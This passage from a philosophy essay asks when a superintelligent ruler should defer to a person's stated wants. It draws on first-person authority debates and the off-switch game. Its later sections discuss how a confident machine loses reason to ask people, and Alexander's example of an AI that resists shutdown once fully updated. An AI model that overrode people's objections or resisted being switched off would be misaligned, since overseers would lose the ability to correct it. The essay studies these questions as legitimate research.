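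A third group may do anything except alter the anthill. It fills other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting the ants, who stay on Earth. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to spread to other planets too, even if that meant slightly different hills. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop at high speed.

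Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that understood space travel would no longer be much like ants. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

The antifungal drug is an easier case than space travel. Ants presumably prefer a living colony to a dead one, and they can want that without understanding the drug. In the same way, a villager can want to survive a flood without understanding the engineering that prevents it, so familiar ends can sometimes justify unfamiliar means. The means are harder to justify when they have side effects that people never thought to forbid, as with the anteater farms, or when people can't understand the outcome itself. If they can't understand the outcome, they may have no preference about it for the ruler to misread, and so no grounds for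 a value objection.

### Asking again as cases arise

A defender of the division can reply that people don't need to state all their ends in advance, because the ruler can come back to them when a decision depends on something they haven't settled. The ruler would then be more like Dewey's shoemaker, who expects the customer to return. This is also much less work for people than ranking 59,049 combinations. The villagers only have to say whether they would give up 15 points of safety for 25 points of community, without working out an exact value for λ.

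But consultation takes time. Suppose a ruler makes 10,000 decisions a day for a city, and one in a hundred depends on an unsettled question of value. Anyone who answered all 100 questions, at five minutes each, would spend more than eight hours a day on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general problem that a society's other essential work would suffer if everyone gave politics the attention it needs.

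Random panels would reduce the burden. If 500 people answered each question, each adult in a city of a million adults would need to answer only one question every 20 days. But most people would then have no say on most questions. Cristina Lafont objects to choosing officials by lot on similar grounds, arguing that citizens have an interest in taking part in governing themselves as well as in having an equal chance to do so. A panel also cannot tell the ruler what moving would be like for a particular resident. The ruler has to ask that resident, and there may not be time to ask when a river is rising.

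The ruler also decides when to ask people and how to word the question. If it wrongly treats a choice as purely technical, it won't ask anyone. When it does ask, the wording can change the answer. In the flu example, Dahl reports, most people choose the programme that certainly saves 200, but most choose the gamble when the same options are worded differently. Sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones. People could reduce these problems by having someone other than the ruler write the questions, and by keeping the right to complain about decisions on which nobody consulted them. Complaining afterwards can work if the decision is reversible, such as a change to a bus timetable, but not if it is irreversible, such as the demolition of a village.

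Consultation works least well for the options that worry Conitzer. He considers the possibility that a talented person could just about understand any one of a superintelligence's ideas after a lifetime of study. People could then still usefully weigh in, though a single answer might take that long. He sees little reason to be confident that people could understand every important idea this way, and notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century.

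People could still tell the ruler what to do with options it cannot explain to them. They might forbid all such options, or allow only those that serve familiar ends such as curing disease. That would be a choice about ends, and people could make it without understanding the options. A complete ban would protect them from the equivalent of anteater farms, but it would also rule out the equivalent of the antifungal drug.

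## The view that people have the last word on what they want

A ruler could agree that people set the ends and still doubt that a resident has reported their own ends correctly. If the resident says that moving is worth 50, the ruler might answer that, based on years of evidence about the resident, the true figure is 80. Many people would find that answer presumptuous, though they wouldn't mind the ruler correcting them about the river. People ordinarily accept that each person has the last word on what they think, feel and want, but philosophers disagree about where this first-person authority comes from and what could override it.

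### Three claims about knowing one's own mind

*There's Something About Authority* (Doyle 2021) separates three claims that people often treat as one. Epistemic privilege is the claim that a person's beliefs about their own mind are more likely to be knowledge than their beliefs about other people's minds. Peculiar method is the claim that people learn about their own minds in a way that nobody else can use, such as introspection. Authority is the claim that hearers give what a person says about their own mind a weight that they don't give to what that person says about other minds.

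None of these implies another. Introspection might be private but unreliable. Gilbert Ryle thought that people learn about themselves much as they learn about others, by observing what they do, except that they have more chances to observe themselves. On a view often associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein, people's authority about their own minds is a rule of conversation and doesn't require special knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) explains that, on this view, someone who answers "I believe that it's raining" with "no, you don't" has misunderstood how people talk about minds.

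A superintelligent ruler would threaten some of these claims more than others. Doyle defines privilege by comparing what a person knows about their own mind with what they know about other minds. The resident could therefore have privilege even if the ruler understood both the resident and their neighbours better than the resident does. A private method doesn't guarantee an advantage either, since a doctor can see from an X-ray that a bone is broken without feeling the patient's pain. The resident needs authority, because the ruler then has to treat the resident's word differently from other evidence.

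People can have authority about their own minds without being infallible, and few philosophers now defend infallibility. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Kate trusts her mother but believes her therapist when he tells her that she doesn't. She is then wrong about her own mind because she deferred to an expert. A widely trusted ruler could cause the same mistake in millions of people, who would then sincerely confirm what it had told them.

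### Davidson's presumption and Doyle's test

In his 1984 account of first-person authority, Donald Davidson argued that when people say what they currently think, feel or want, hearers should presume that they are right. Hearers need not presume this when people describe somebody else's mind. Davidson attributed the difference to language, because hearers have to work out what a speaker's words mean, while speakers usually cannot be wrong about what their own words mean. This makes it hard to suppose that the resident is wrong about most of what they want, but they could still be wrong about the move.

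One problem with Davidson's presumption is that it may not apply only to what people say about their own minds. Tyler Burge argues that hearers may accept anything intelligible that they are told, unless they have stronger reasons not to. If someone says that a train is not running, a hearer may believe it without checking. On Burge's principle, people's statements about trains and about other people's minds are presumed true too. If Burge is wrong, and hearers always need independent evidence before they trust a speaker, many statements about one's own mind lose the presumption, because the speaker's word is often the hearer's only evidence.

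Doyle's solution is to look at what it takes to defeat the presumption. To reject what someone says about their own current, conscious state of mind, a hearer needs both evidence that it is false and evidence for an explanation of how the speaker went wrong. Suppose someone says that Tom, a mutual friend, is upset because the Astros lost. A hearer who knows that Tom doesn't care about baseball can reject this without any idea why the speaker got it wrong. But if the speaker says, "I want a cup of coffee," and the hearer knows that the speaker doesn't drink coffee, Doyle thinks the hearer should still believe it, unless there is also evidence that the speaker is, say, drunk, confused, self-deceived or trying to fit in.

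The hearer doesn't have to state the explanation, and it may even turn out to be false, as long as the evidence supported it. But the hearer does need one, which makes first-person authority different from expertise. Doyle points out that a hearer with good enough evidence can reject an expert's claim without explaining the expert's mistake. *Expressing First-Person Authority*, by the philosopher Matthew Parrott, describes the standard account, on which people trust self-reports, as they trust doctors and mechanics, because the speaker is best placed to know. The difference matters under a superintelligent ruler, because if people were only experts on what they want, a better expert could replace them.

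### Whether the test is too strong or too weak

Barz (2023), in *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority*, rejects Doyle's test. He first imagines a hearer who believes, from watching conspiracy videos, that aliens implant devices that distort people's judgments about what they want. When the coffee drinker blinks oddly, the hearer thinks he has evidence that a device has distorted the drinker's judgment. It would be irresponsible to disbelieve someone on such grounds. Doyle can reply that the evidence must actually support the hearer's explanation, not just seem to him to support it, and Barz accepts that this would answer the alien example.

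His other case is harder to answer. Ralph, a philosophy professor, says he believes that men and women are equally intelligent, but he consistently treats women as less intelligent. In Barz's version, everyone who knows Ralph can see that he is wrong about what he believes. He may be lying to keep his colleagues' respect, or deceiving himself to protect his self-image, and the evidence supports both explanations equally. If Doyle's test requires evidence for one specific explanation, nobody can meet it, and hearers must take Ralph at his word. If it requires only evidence that some explanation exists, it adds nothing to the evidence that Ralph is wrong, because every mistake has a cause.

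The same problem could arise in the village. Suppose the ruler is 95 per cent sure that the resident's 50 is wrong. It sees three possible explanations for the error: fear of upheaval (40 per cent), loyalty to a neighbour who refuses to leave (35 per cent) and a misunderstanding of the question (20 per cent). No single explanation is more likely than not, so the strict version of the test would protect the 50. This seems too lenient when the figure is almost certainly wrong. The protection could also easily be lost, since a few more weeks of observation might raise the probability of the first explanation to 90 per cent.

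A compromise would let the ruler reject the report if it had good evidence that one of a short list of recognised errors had occurred, even if it could not tell which. This still demands more than showing that the report is false, so the requirement would not be empty. The resident could also contest the ruler's explanations if it had to state them, which Doyle does not require of ordinary hearers. They could reply, for example, that they have moved house four times without minding the upheaval. But a superintelligence might be able to invent a plausible error for anyone, so somebody else would have to check that its evidence supported the explanation.

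Benjamin Winokur defends a milder idea in *There Is Something to the Authority Thesis* (2022). On this view, other things being equal, a hearer has more justification for believing Susan when she says she has a toothache than for believing Peggy when she says Susan has one. Barz replies that in both cases the hearer would need to see Susan groan, find decay in her tooth and examine a brain scan to be fully justified. If both cases need the same amount of extra evidence, he argues, they must start from the same level of justification.

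That argument is weak, because strong evidence can make a difference in starting probabilities too small to notice. Suppose Susan's toothache is 95 per cent likely given her own word and 80 per cent likely given Peggy's. If the other evidence is 1,000 times more probable when Susan has a toothache than when she hasn't, both probabilities rise above 99.9 per cent. The argument therefore doesn't refute Winokur's idea, but the idea offers the resident little help. Equally strong evidence against the toothache would reduce the 95 per cent to about 2 per cent. If first-person authority is only extra credibility, enough contrary data from the ruler will outweigh it.

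### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) offers a different explanation of first-person authority, a form of agentialism. Agentialism holds that people have this authority because they make up their own minds, not because they observe them well. Moran builds on an example from Gareth Evans. When people are asked whether they believe there will be a third world war, they think about the world rather than search their memory for a belief, and they report their conclusion as what they believe.

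People often work out what they want by thinking about the options. A resident who is asked whether they want to move may think about the neighbours, the stairs in the new flat and their children's school. By the end, the resident has usually decided what they want as well as found it out. Victoria McGeer, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, compares a passenger, who may see perfectly well where the car is going, with a driver, who knows because they are steering it.

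Moran's case for trusting such answers starts from the claim that nobody could sensibly weigh reasons for and against a belief without assuming that the outcome would determine what they believed. Anyone who reasons is therefore entitled to assume this, and so to report their conclusion as their belief. The same goes for intentions. Moran borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler, who concludes that he should stop gambling and then studies his own record to predict whether he will. The prediction may be accurate and useful to his family, but while he treats whether he will stop as something to predict, he has not committed himself to stopping.

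This explains why a prediction of someone's answer cannot replace the answer. A registrar may be certain that a bride will say "I do", but she isn't married until she says it. On Annalisa Coliva's similar account of wanting, a rational person who sincerely says "I want this" commits to its being worth having, much as someone who says "I promise" creates a promise. McGeer adds that people then act so as to make their statements true. If the ruler moves the resident out based on a prediction, the resident never gets the chance to do that.

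### Gertler's two jurors

In *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, Gertler defends the rival view, empiricism, which holds that people know their own attitudes through evidence or some other reliable process. Gertler accepts that agentialists have a theory of knowledge, because they claim that being a rational agent entitles a person to make judgments about their own attitudes. Agentialism can at first seem to be about something other than knowledge, because someone knows where their dog is only if the dog's location controls what they believe about it, whereas agentialists describe people controlling the attitudes they are supposed to know.

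She takes their main argument from Burge. Rational people have to check their beliefs against the evidence, which requires knowing what they believe. If the check shows a belief is unfounded, they should give it up immediately. Burge thinks this could not happen if people merely observed their beliefs, because an observed belief would be like an object in front of them, and they would still have to find a way to get rid of it. He concludes that people must know their own beliefs in some other way.

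Gertler replies with an example of two jurors who both believe that a defendant is guilty. Both might discover this belief by picturing the defendant and noticing that he seems guilty. Each then realises that the evidence against the defendant is weak. One juror's belief disappears at once. The other's persists, and he has to wear it down by repeatedly imagining the defendant at home in bed. Their reasons affect their beliefs differently, but the jurors may have discovered those beliefs through exactly the same kind of evidence. So the immediate response to reasons that Burge cares about does not require a special kind of self-knowledge.

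Gertler says that the juror who immediately loses her belief is in the "agential position", meaning that she can act on her reasons directly. Gertler compares the other juror with Sebastian Gallegos, a Marine who lost an arm. Before his injury he could simply raise his arm to salute an officer, but with a new prosthetic arm he would first have to think about flexing a muscle that no longer existed. Because the first juror's beliefs follow her evidence, she can also reliably infer from the weakness of the evidence that she no longer believes the defendant is guilty.

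Gertler claims to have answered an argument for agentialism, not to have refuted the view. But her reply exposes a difficulty for the resident, because others can investigate whether someone's attitudes follow their conclusions. If the gambler has sworn off gambling eleven times, the ruler has good reason to doubt that his twelfth resolution will last. The ruler might find that the resident, too, often resolves to want one thing and then wants another.

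Moran could accept that forecast and still deny that it settles what the ruler should do. The gambler's record shows what he is likely to do, but his resolution expresses which of his reasons he wants to act on. A ruler that serves his wants has to choose whether to go by his likely behaviour or his resolution, and a more accurate forecast would not settle that choice.

### Cravings and commitments

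Agentialism fits some wants much better than others. A person can settle whether they want to change careers by thinking about reasons, but they have to taste coriander to find out whether they like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most versions of agentialism apply only to attitudes that respond to reasons. Many basic desires don't, and neither do some beliefs, such as a superstition that someone knows is silly but can't stop believing. Agentialists generally say that people can know these attitudes only by observing themselves. If so, a better observer might know a person's attitudes of this kind better than the person does.

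Doyle's request for coffee might report a craving or announce a decision to have coffee with everyone else. Doyle's test covers both, because it applies to any current conscious state. Agentialism in its usual form explains the speaker's special authority only over the decision.

Coliva extends her version to desires that people hold for reasons. McGeer's applies more widely, since someone who says they want to go to the beach can live up to that claim by going, though going doesn't make them enjoy it. Winokur argues in *Authority As (Qualified) Indubitability* (2023) that different kinds of self-report are beyond doubt in different ways and for different people. That suits wanting, which includes both yearnings that people find in themselves and aims that they adopt.

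Krista Lawlor's example of a woman called Katherine involves both a fact about what someone wants and a decision about what to do. While putting away her son's baby clothes, Katherine lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. She notices something like envy when a friend announces a pregnancy. She interprets these reactions as a desire for another child. A ruler with records of her moods might have reached that interpretation sooner and with more confidence. But once Katherine knows she has the desire, she still has to decide whether to try for a child, and she could decide against it without being wrong about the desire.

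Lawlor also criticizes the idea that authorship secures authority. *Elusive reasons* (2003) draws on psychological research suggesting that people can author their own attitudes and still report them without authority. Deliberation can also change what people want, which makes it a poor way to find out what they wanted before. A resident who deliberates on Tuesday may form a preference they didn't have on Monday. This matters less to an agentialist, because the resident now stands behind Tuesday's preference, though it does matter who chose what the resident thought about in the meantime.

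### Verdicts from machines

Systems that predict people's wants already exist. The iHub research project *Do algorithms know better?* (2024), at Radboud University in the Netherlands, examines how they challenge the liberal idea that individuals know best. Doyle argues in *Listening to algorithms* (2024) that handing the investigation of one's own mind to an AI is somehow out of place. Doyle compares this with the use of algorithms in criminal law, where people also feel entitled to be treated as exceptions to a verdict that rests on a certain kind of evidence.

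A standard puzzle about statistical evidence shows why someone might feel this way. Suppose a film shows 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attacking a guard, but nobody can make out which prisoner stood aside. Each prisoner is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, yet many people would refuse to convict any of them on the film alone. They might still convict a prisoner on the word of an eyewitness who is right 95 per cent of the time. The film would look the same whether or not that prisoner had joined in, whereas the eyewitness's testimony probably depends on what the prisoner did.

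The resident could make the same complaint if the ruler's 80 came from a study of similar people, 99 per cent of whom valued moving at about that level. But the ruler could respond as a good prosecutor would, by gathering evidence about this resident, such as their letters, their spending and a record of how they reacted to earlier moves. If the only problem with the 80 were that it rested on statistics about other people, better surveillance would solve it.

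Doyle therefore turns to agentialism for an account of first-person authority that could justify the demand to be an exception. If wanting is partly deciding, the resident's preference may still be open when the ruler delivers its verdict, and the resident's answer helps to settle it. The prisoner's guilt, by contrast, was fixed before the trial, and nothing he says in court can change it. This objection goes further than the complaint about statistics, since it would apply even to a perfectly tailored prediction.

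Doyle also raised the general question in *Might Technology Undermine First-Person Authority?* Ning Fan responded in 2025 with a critique, *Why AI is not an Epistemic Authority Regarding Our Own Minds*, and Doyle replied in *Don't Take their Word for it*. An AI would be an epistemic authority on people's minds, in Lange's sense, only if people correctly recognised that it knew their minds better than they did. It is hard to see how they could recognise this without relying on what people say about themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about pain, which a brain scan can identify only because researchers have already matched scans with people's reports of pain.

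This makes it hard to show that self-reports are wrong in general, but it would not stop an AI from correcting particular ones. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot and cold, and later let them overrule their sense of touch. An AI trained on millions of self-reports could similarly learn to detect reports that don't fit the rest of a person's behaviour. The comparison works best for cravings and moods, which, like temperature, exist before anyone reports them, and less well for preferences that the person has not yet formed.

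On the standard account, people's authority over their own minds is a kind of expertise, so they would lose their special claim to be believed about their minds if an AI became the greater expert. An agentialist could accept the AI's expertise and still hold that people have to make up their own minds. The dispute over whether AI could be an epistemic authority therefore matters most if the standard account is right.

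### Whether anyone else could have the authority

Some philosophers claim that first-person authority is non-transferable, meaning that nobody else can match or surpass it. Winokur (2024), in *Extended mentality and ascriptive authority*, tests this claim against the idea that parts of a person's mind might lie outside their head. The best-known example, from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. If the notebook's entries are among Otto's beliefs, someone else could read it and learn what he believes as easily as he can. Winokur argues that such cases threaten to show that first-person authority is transferable on popular accounts of it, but that a less popular account can keep it non-transferable.

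Suppose the resident keeps a list of priorities on a digital assistant and consults it before every big decision. If the list counts as part of the resident's mind, a ruler with access to the assistant could inspect that part directly, and might remember it better than the resident does. If authority over what the resident wants depended on having better access to the resident's mind, the resident would then have no advantage over the ruler. But the resident might still be the only one who can revise the list by reconsidering what matters to them. A ruler that edited the list would change the resident's priorities, or tamper with the record of them, without the resident having reconsidered anything.

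### What the resident can say with authority

First-person authority doesn't cover everything the resident might say against the order. "I would be miserable in the new flat" is a prediction, and Doyle's test applies only to statements about current states of mind. Even "moving is worth 50" is an odd thing to know by introspection, since the figure compares moving with a gamble. But the resident can object without that figure by saying, "I would rather stay, even with a flood risk of 0.3." If that is true, moving is worth less than 70 to them, which is enough to reverse the decision.

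The ruler might be able to satisfy Doyle's test. Suppose the resident said much the same before two earlier moves, and their diary shows that both times they mainly dreaded the packing and mistook this for attachment to the place. The ruler then has evidence that the resident's report is false and evidence of how they went wrong. A superintelligence would be good at finding such patterns. If the resident's authority is only a presumption, even a strong one, they will sometimes lose that authority, and more often as the ruler improves.

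Under agentialism, the resident has a better reply. They can read the diary, admit that they dread packing, and still decide that living among lifelong neighbours matters more to them than the ruler had assumed. The ruler cannot refute this by showing that the resident misread an earlier feeling, because the resident is now making a decision rather than reporting a feeling. The ruler can still doubt that the decision will last.

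How much this reply protects the resident depends on how much of their preference comes from something they have decided. Suppose staying is worth 70 points and the ruler values moving at 80, but the resident values moving at 50. Of the 30-point difference, 20 points come from a commitment to their neighbours and 10 from dislike of the new estate. If the ruler shows that the dislike is a passing irritation and restores those 10 points, moving is worth 60 and staying is still better. But if the commitment accounts for only 5 points and the dislike for 25, correcting for the dislike raises moving to 75, and the order to leave stands.

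First-person authority also partly explains why the ruler should treat the resident differently from the woman next door, who puts the flood risk at 0.1. She and the resident have equal authority over their own minds, so if she says she believes the risk is 0.1, the ruler should accept that she believes it. An agentialist would add that she made up her mind to believe it. But the ruler needs the probability of a flood for its calculation, and her belief doesn't change what the river will do. In the resident's case, the ruler needs to know what the resident wants, which the resident's decision can change.

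## The view that the ruler can know people's wants better than they do

Even if the resident makes up their own mind, the ruler might have predicted the decision. It might also know about cravings and habits that the resident has never noticed. On a rival view, "I would rather stay" is therefore evidence, usually good evidence, which the ruler should weigh alongside everything else it knows about the resident. On this view, other evidence can outweigh an objection about values, just as it can outweigh an objection about facts.

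The historian Yuval Noah Harari predicts that algorithms will know people better than people know themselves, and his book *Homo Deus* (2017) ends by asking what will then happen to politics and daily life. He expects people to let algorithms choose their careers and spouses, much as they let Spotify choose their music. Governments may then ask why a fallible parent should pick a child's school if Google knows where the child would do best.

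One practical reason to doubt this view is that people have little cause to trust algorithms that companies build for profit. Another is that the biggest decisions in a life often depend on circumstances so particular that no useful data exist. A well-meaning superintelligence would avoid the first problem and might reduce the second by reasoning about one person in detail. But Harari's political conclusion needs a further premise, because a liberal state may have reasons for letting parents choose schools other than a belief that parents choose best. It could accept that Google chooses better and still leave the choice to them.

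### Why self-reports might be only evidence

The best argument for treating self-reports as evidence starts from the claim in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) that people learn what they value partly by inferring it from their past choices, feelings and imaginings. An environmentalist whose family lives a flight away may not know whether family or their carbon footprint matters more to them until they have to choose. Other people can see some of this evidence, and close friends sometimes notice a pattern the person has missed. A ruler with a full record of someone's choices would have more of this evidence than any friend and would reason better from it. If the resident arrived at the 50 by inference, the ruler could make the same inference more accurately.

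Giubilini and colleagues propose something gentler, a personalised language model that helps people reflect on their values. They think that choices partly create those values, which limits what anyone could infer about them before people choose.

*Better than they know themselves?* (Razinsky, 2023) argues that a machine's knowledge of a person cannot be better than the person's self-understanding, because the two differ in kind. People experience events as happening to them, care about them and keep reinterpreting them in light of the rest of their lives, whereas an algorithm produces classifications and predictions. Razinsky admits that people understand themselves badly, but considers these failures part of being a person, so a perfect account without them would fail to describe the person.

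This helps the resident little, because Razinsky also accepts that algorithms may outperform people's knowledge of themselves. If the ruler correctly estimated the resident's figure for moving without understanding the resident, it would still reach the right answer by its formula. How often machines get such figures right is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what they are predicting.

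### What a ruler gains by asking

If self-reports are evidence, the ruler should ask for them whenever they are worth having. Computer scientists have studied when that is, using models called assistance games. In these games, a machine's only goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it has to learn from what the person does. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, introduced the best-known example. In it, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

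In the flood case, the plan is to move the resident, and U is the resident's net benefit from moving. Staying is worth 70, so U is +10 if moving is worth 80, as the ruler believes, and −20 if it is worth 50, as the resident says. Leaving the resident alone counts as 0. A resident who always answers correctly will accept the move when U is positive and refuse it when U is negative, so the value of asking is

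E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the expected benefit if the ruler asks, and the second is the highest expected benefit it can get without asking. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that the move is worth +10 rather than −20. Moving the resident without asking has an expected benefit of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the ruler asks, the resident blocks the move in the bad case, so the expected benefit rises by 2, to 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the ruler is 99 per cent sure, asking raises the expected benefit only from 9.7 to 9.9.

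But people make mistakes, and a resident who answers wrongly 5 per cent of the time will refuse some good moves and accept a few bad ones. When the ruler is 90 per cent sure that a move is good, asking such a resident is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 20 = 8.45.

| | Ruler 90% sure | Ruler 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Move the resident without asking | 7 | 9.7 |
| Ask a resident who is never wrong | 9 | 9.9 |
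| Ask a resident who is wrong 5% of the time | 8.45 | about 9.4 |

Asking this resident is no longer worthwhile once the ruler is more than about 97.4 per cent sure. At 99 per cent, asking would be worthwhile only if the resident were wrong less than about 2 per cent of the time. So the better the ruler knows people, the more reliable their answers must be to be useful.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this more generally. If the person always chooses correctly, a machine that thinks its plan might be good or bad for them does best to wait. A machine that is certain of the person's preferences has reason to wait only if the person never errs. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. A confident superintelligence might see most adults the same way. Designers can't solve the problem by making a machine less sure than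 its evidence warrants, because that would make it less useful.

In the off-switch game, the person's answer is binding once the machine has asked. A ruler that treats the answer only as evidence can overrule it. Suppose the ruler starts out 99 per cent sure that moving a resident is better, and the resident, who is right 95 per cent of the time, says no. By Bayes' rule, the probability that moving is better is still 0.0495 / (0.0495 + 0.0095), or about 84 per cent, and moving the resident has an expected benefit of about 5 points. If the ruler had started out 90 per cent sure, the same answer would have reduced the probability to 32 per cent, and the ruler should have accepted it.

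### When the ruler has nothing left to learn

A machine that defers only because it is unsure will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Scott Alexander illustrates it in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The humans tell the AI that it doesn't know the colour, so it should let them switch it off and pursue their own goals. It asks what the colour is, is told "red", and starts making red paperclips. It needed people only for that information, so it has no further reason to obey them. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off even before it asks.

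Alexander also reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. Russell replied that such an AI could arise only if its designers had given it starting assumptions that ruled out what people really want. He added that if its final estimate were close enough to give people 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, they would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule that people now know how to state would leave the AI with disastrously wrong values when it stops. Alexander thinks their disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people's preferences that nobody could correct.

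If such a ruler has learned a resident's values wrongly, it may already have predicted the resident's objection and attributed it to error. The objection would then fail when the resident most needs it to work. The ruler would be just as confident as if it had learned the values correctly, in which case the objection would be a mistake.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a machine can sometimes do better by acting without asking the person it helps, even if that person always chooses rationally, when the person lacks some of the machine's information. In one example, a machine helps someone delete files. The machine knows which version of the operating system the code suits, and the person knows which version they have. They score 1 point on average if the machine always asks before running the code, and 1.75 if it asks only about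 newer code. This is because a mismatch does little harm with older code, while newer code might crash the computer. Garber and colleagues also prove that a machine that observes everything the person observes need never defer. In this model, then, the ruler has reason to defer to a resident only while the resident knows something about their own wants that the ruler doesn't.

A ruler can also misjudge people who are torn between options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a machine will stay under the control of imperfectly rational people only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what they want. They also show that someone who must choose between two options they cannot rank can look irrational. A resident torn between safety and staying near their neighbours might say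 "stay" on Monday and "move" on Thursday. The ruler would record a high error rate, although the resident had no settled preference to be wrong about, and the ruler would then have less reason to ask next time. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that AI systems must allow for incomplete preferences.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise warns that the case for deference weakens if the machine is overconfident or the person is irrational. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the off-switch result assumes the AI is already trying to satisfy a person's preferences, and that getting an AI to do so is a hard unsolved problem. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that an AI pursuing the goal accepts changes to it. Benavoli and colleagues would have shutdown instructions take absolute priority over the machine's other tasks. A ruler built on either plan could accept correction even when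 it was sure that people were mistaken. People would then have a veto that didn't depend on what they knew, but it couldn't be justified by the ruler's need for their information.

### What a better-informed self would want

The ruler might instead appeal to what the resident would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Philosophers call these idealised preferences. In an influential account published in 1986, Peter Railton argued that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

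In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a similar standard for a superintelligence. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It should do so only where these extrapolated wishes agree. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he later restated the conditions as people knowing everything the AI knows, thinking as fast as it does and knowing themselves perfectly.

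These improvements range from tiny to vast. Yudkowsky calls their size "distance", which depends largely on how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the actual person. The distance is short in the case of box B, which Fred will accept as soon as someone shows him what is inside. It is greater if Fred decides to kill Steve and says that he is protecting other people. His real motive is hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified if he saw his motive clearly. An AI that understood this would conclude that Fred doesn't want the murder in the relevant sense, but it might have to argue with him for a long time to convince him. At the greatest distances, the person would find the extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

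David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could have all the information that such accounts require. To compare two lives fully, a person has to know what each is like to live, and some lives feel as they do only to people who know no other. An idealised resident who remembered living in fifty cities could no longer experience the village as someone who had never left it. If they forgot each life before trying the next, it is hard to see how they could compare them. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that so much information would also change a person's character, and asked why the actual person should accept the verdict of someone so different.

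These objections are much weaker against small improvements. Lonnie needs one medical fact, and learning it won't turn him into a different person. A resident who visits the new flat before deciding is in a similar position. But if the ruler predicts what the resident would want after decades of imagined education, Conitzer's doubt about the ants that understood space travel applies.

### Choices that change the chooser

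Ordinary life changes people too. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what they could not have learned without it and changes what they value. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. Nobody knows beforehand what it will be like for them, and someone who loved parties may come to prefer evenings at home. Leaving the village might be transformative for someone who has never lived anywhere else. If so, the resident has poor grounds for saying 50, but the ruler may not have good grounds for saying 80 either.

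In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) argues that AI cannot settle such choices rationally, even if it draws correct conclusions from all the relevant data. It can collect reports from people who have made the same choice, but it cannot reliably convert their ratings into this person's scale of value. Personal data alone don't solve the problem. For example, to infer how someone would value parenthood from how often they watch baby videos, the AI must add a generalisation, usually from other people. Villiger concludes that the prediction does not rest on the person's own values about the outcome.

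That seems too strong, because people who forecast their own reactions also have to generalise. If the ruler's forecasts kept proving accurate, their origin in data about other people would be a weak reason to ignore them. But Villiger makes a better point, which holds even if the forecasts are perfect. Suppose the resident values moving at 50 now and would value it at 80 a year after the move, on a common scale. If w is the weight on the later preference, moving beats staying when

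50(1 − w) + 80w > 70

so w must exceed 2/3. The ruler can know both figures and still not know w. How much a person's future preferences should count against their present ones is a question about values, and no forecast answers it.

Villiger also discusses what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, in which neither option is better but they aren't equally good either. Someone might face such a choice between medicine and philosophy. Chang thinks they can create a new reason to prefer one career by committing to it. An AI that sees only their behaviour can't easily tell this commitment from a preference they had all along, so it might announce that they prefer medicine when they have yet to choose. Even if the ruler predicted the decision, then, the agentialist can reply that predicting a commitment is different from finding a reason that already favoured it.

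Designers of personalised AI advisers face the same question about time. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines an adviser with one model of the user as they are and another of the person they hope to become. Its advice is meant to bring the two closer together, but both keep changing. An adviser that sticks to the user's original values ("drops anchor") may hold them to ideals they have outgrown, while one that follows every change ("chases the horizon") may mistake a lapse of willpower for a new ideal. In one of Lang's examples, a user asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. If the user is a vegetarian who wants to say yes, they may be giving in to temptation, or they may have come to care more about hospitality.

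Lang proposes that the adviser reason with users, confront them with conflicts between their stated values, their aspirations and their behaviour, and let them help decide which changes are genuine. This is a sensible design for the product Lang has in mind, which people adopt voluntarily and whose advice they can always ignore. Conversation would help under a ruler too, but if the resident and the ruler still disagreed afterwards, the ruler would have to decide whose answer to follow.

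### Whether the actual person can object to the ideal one

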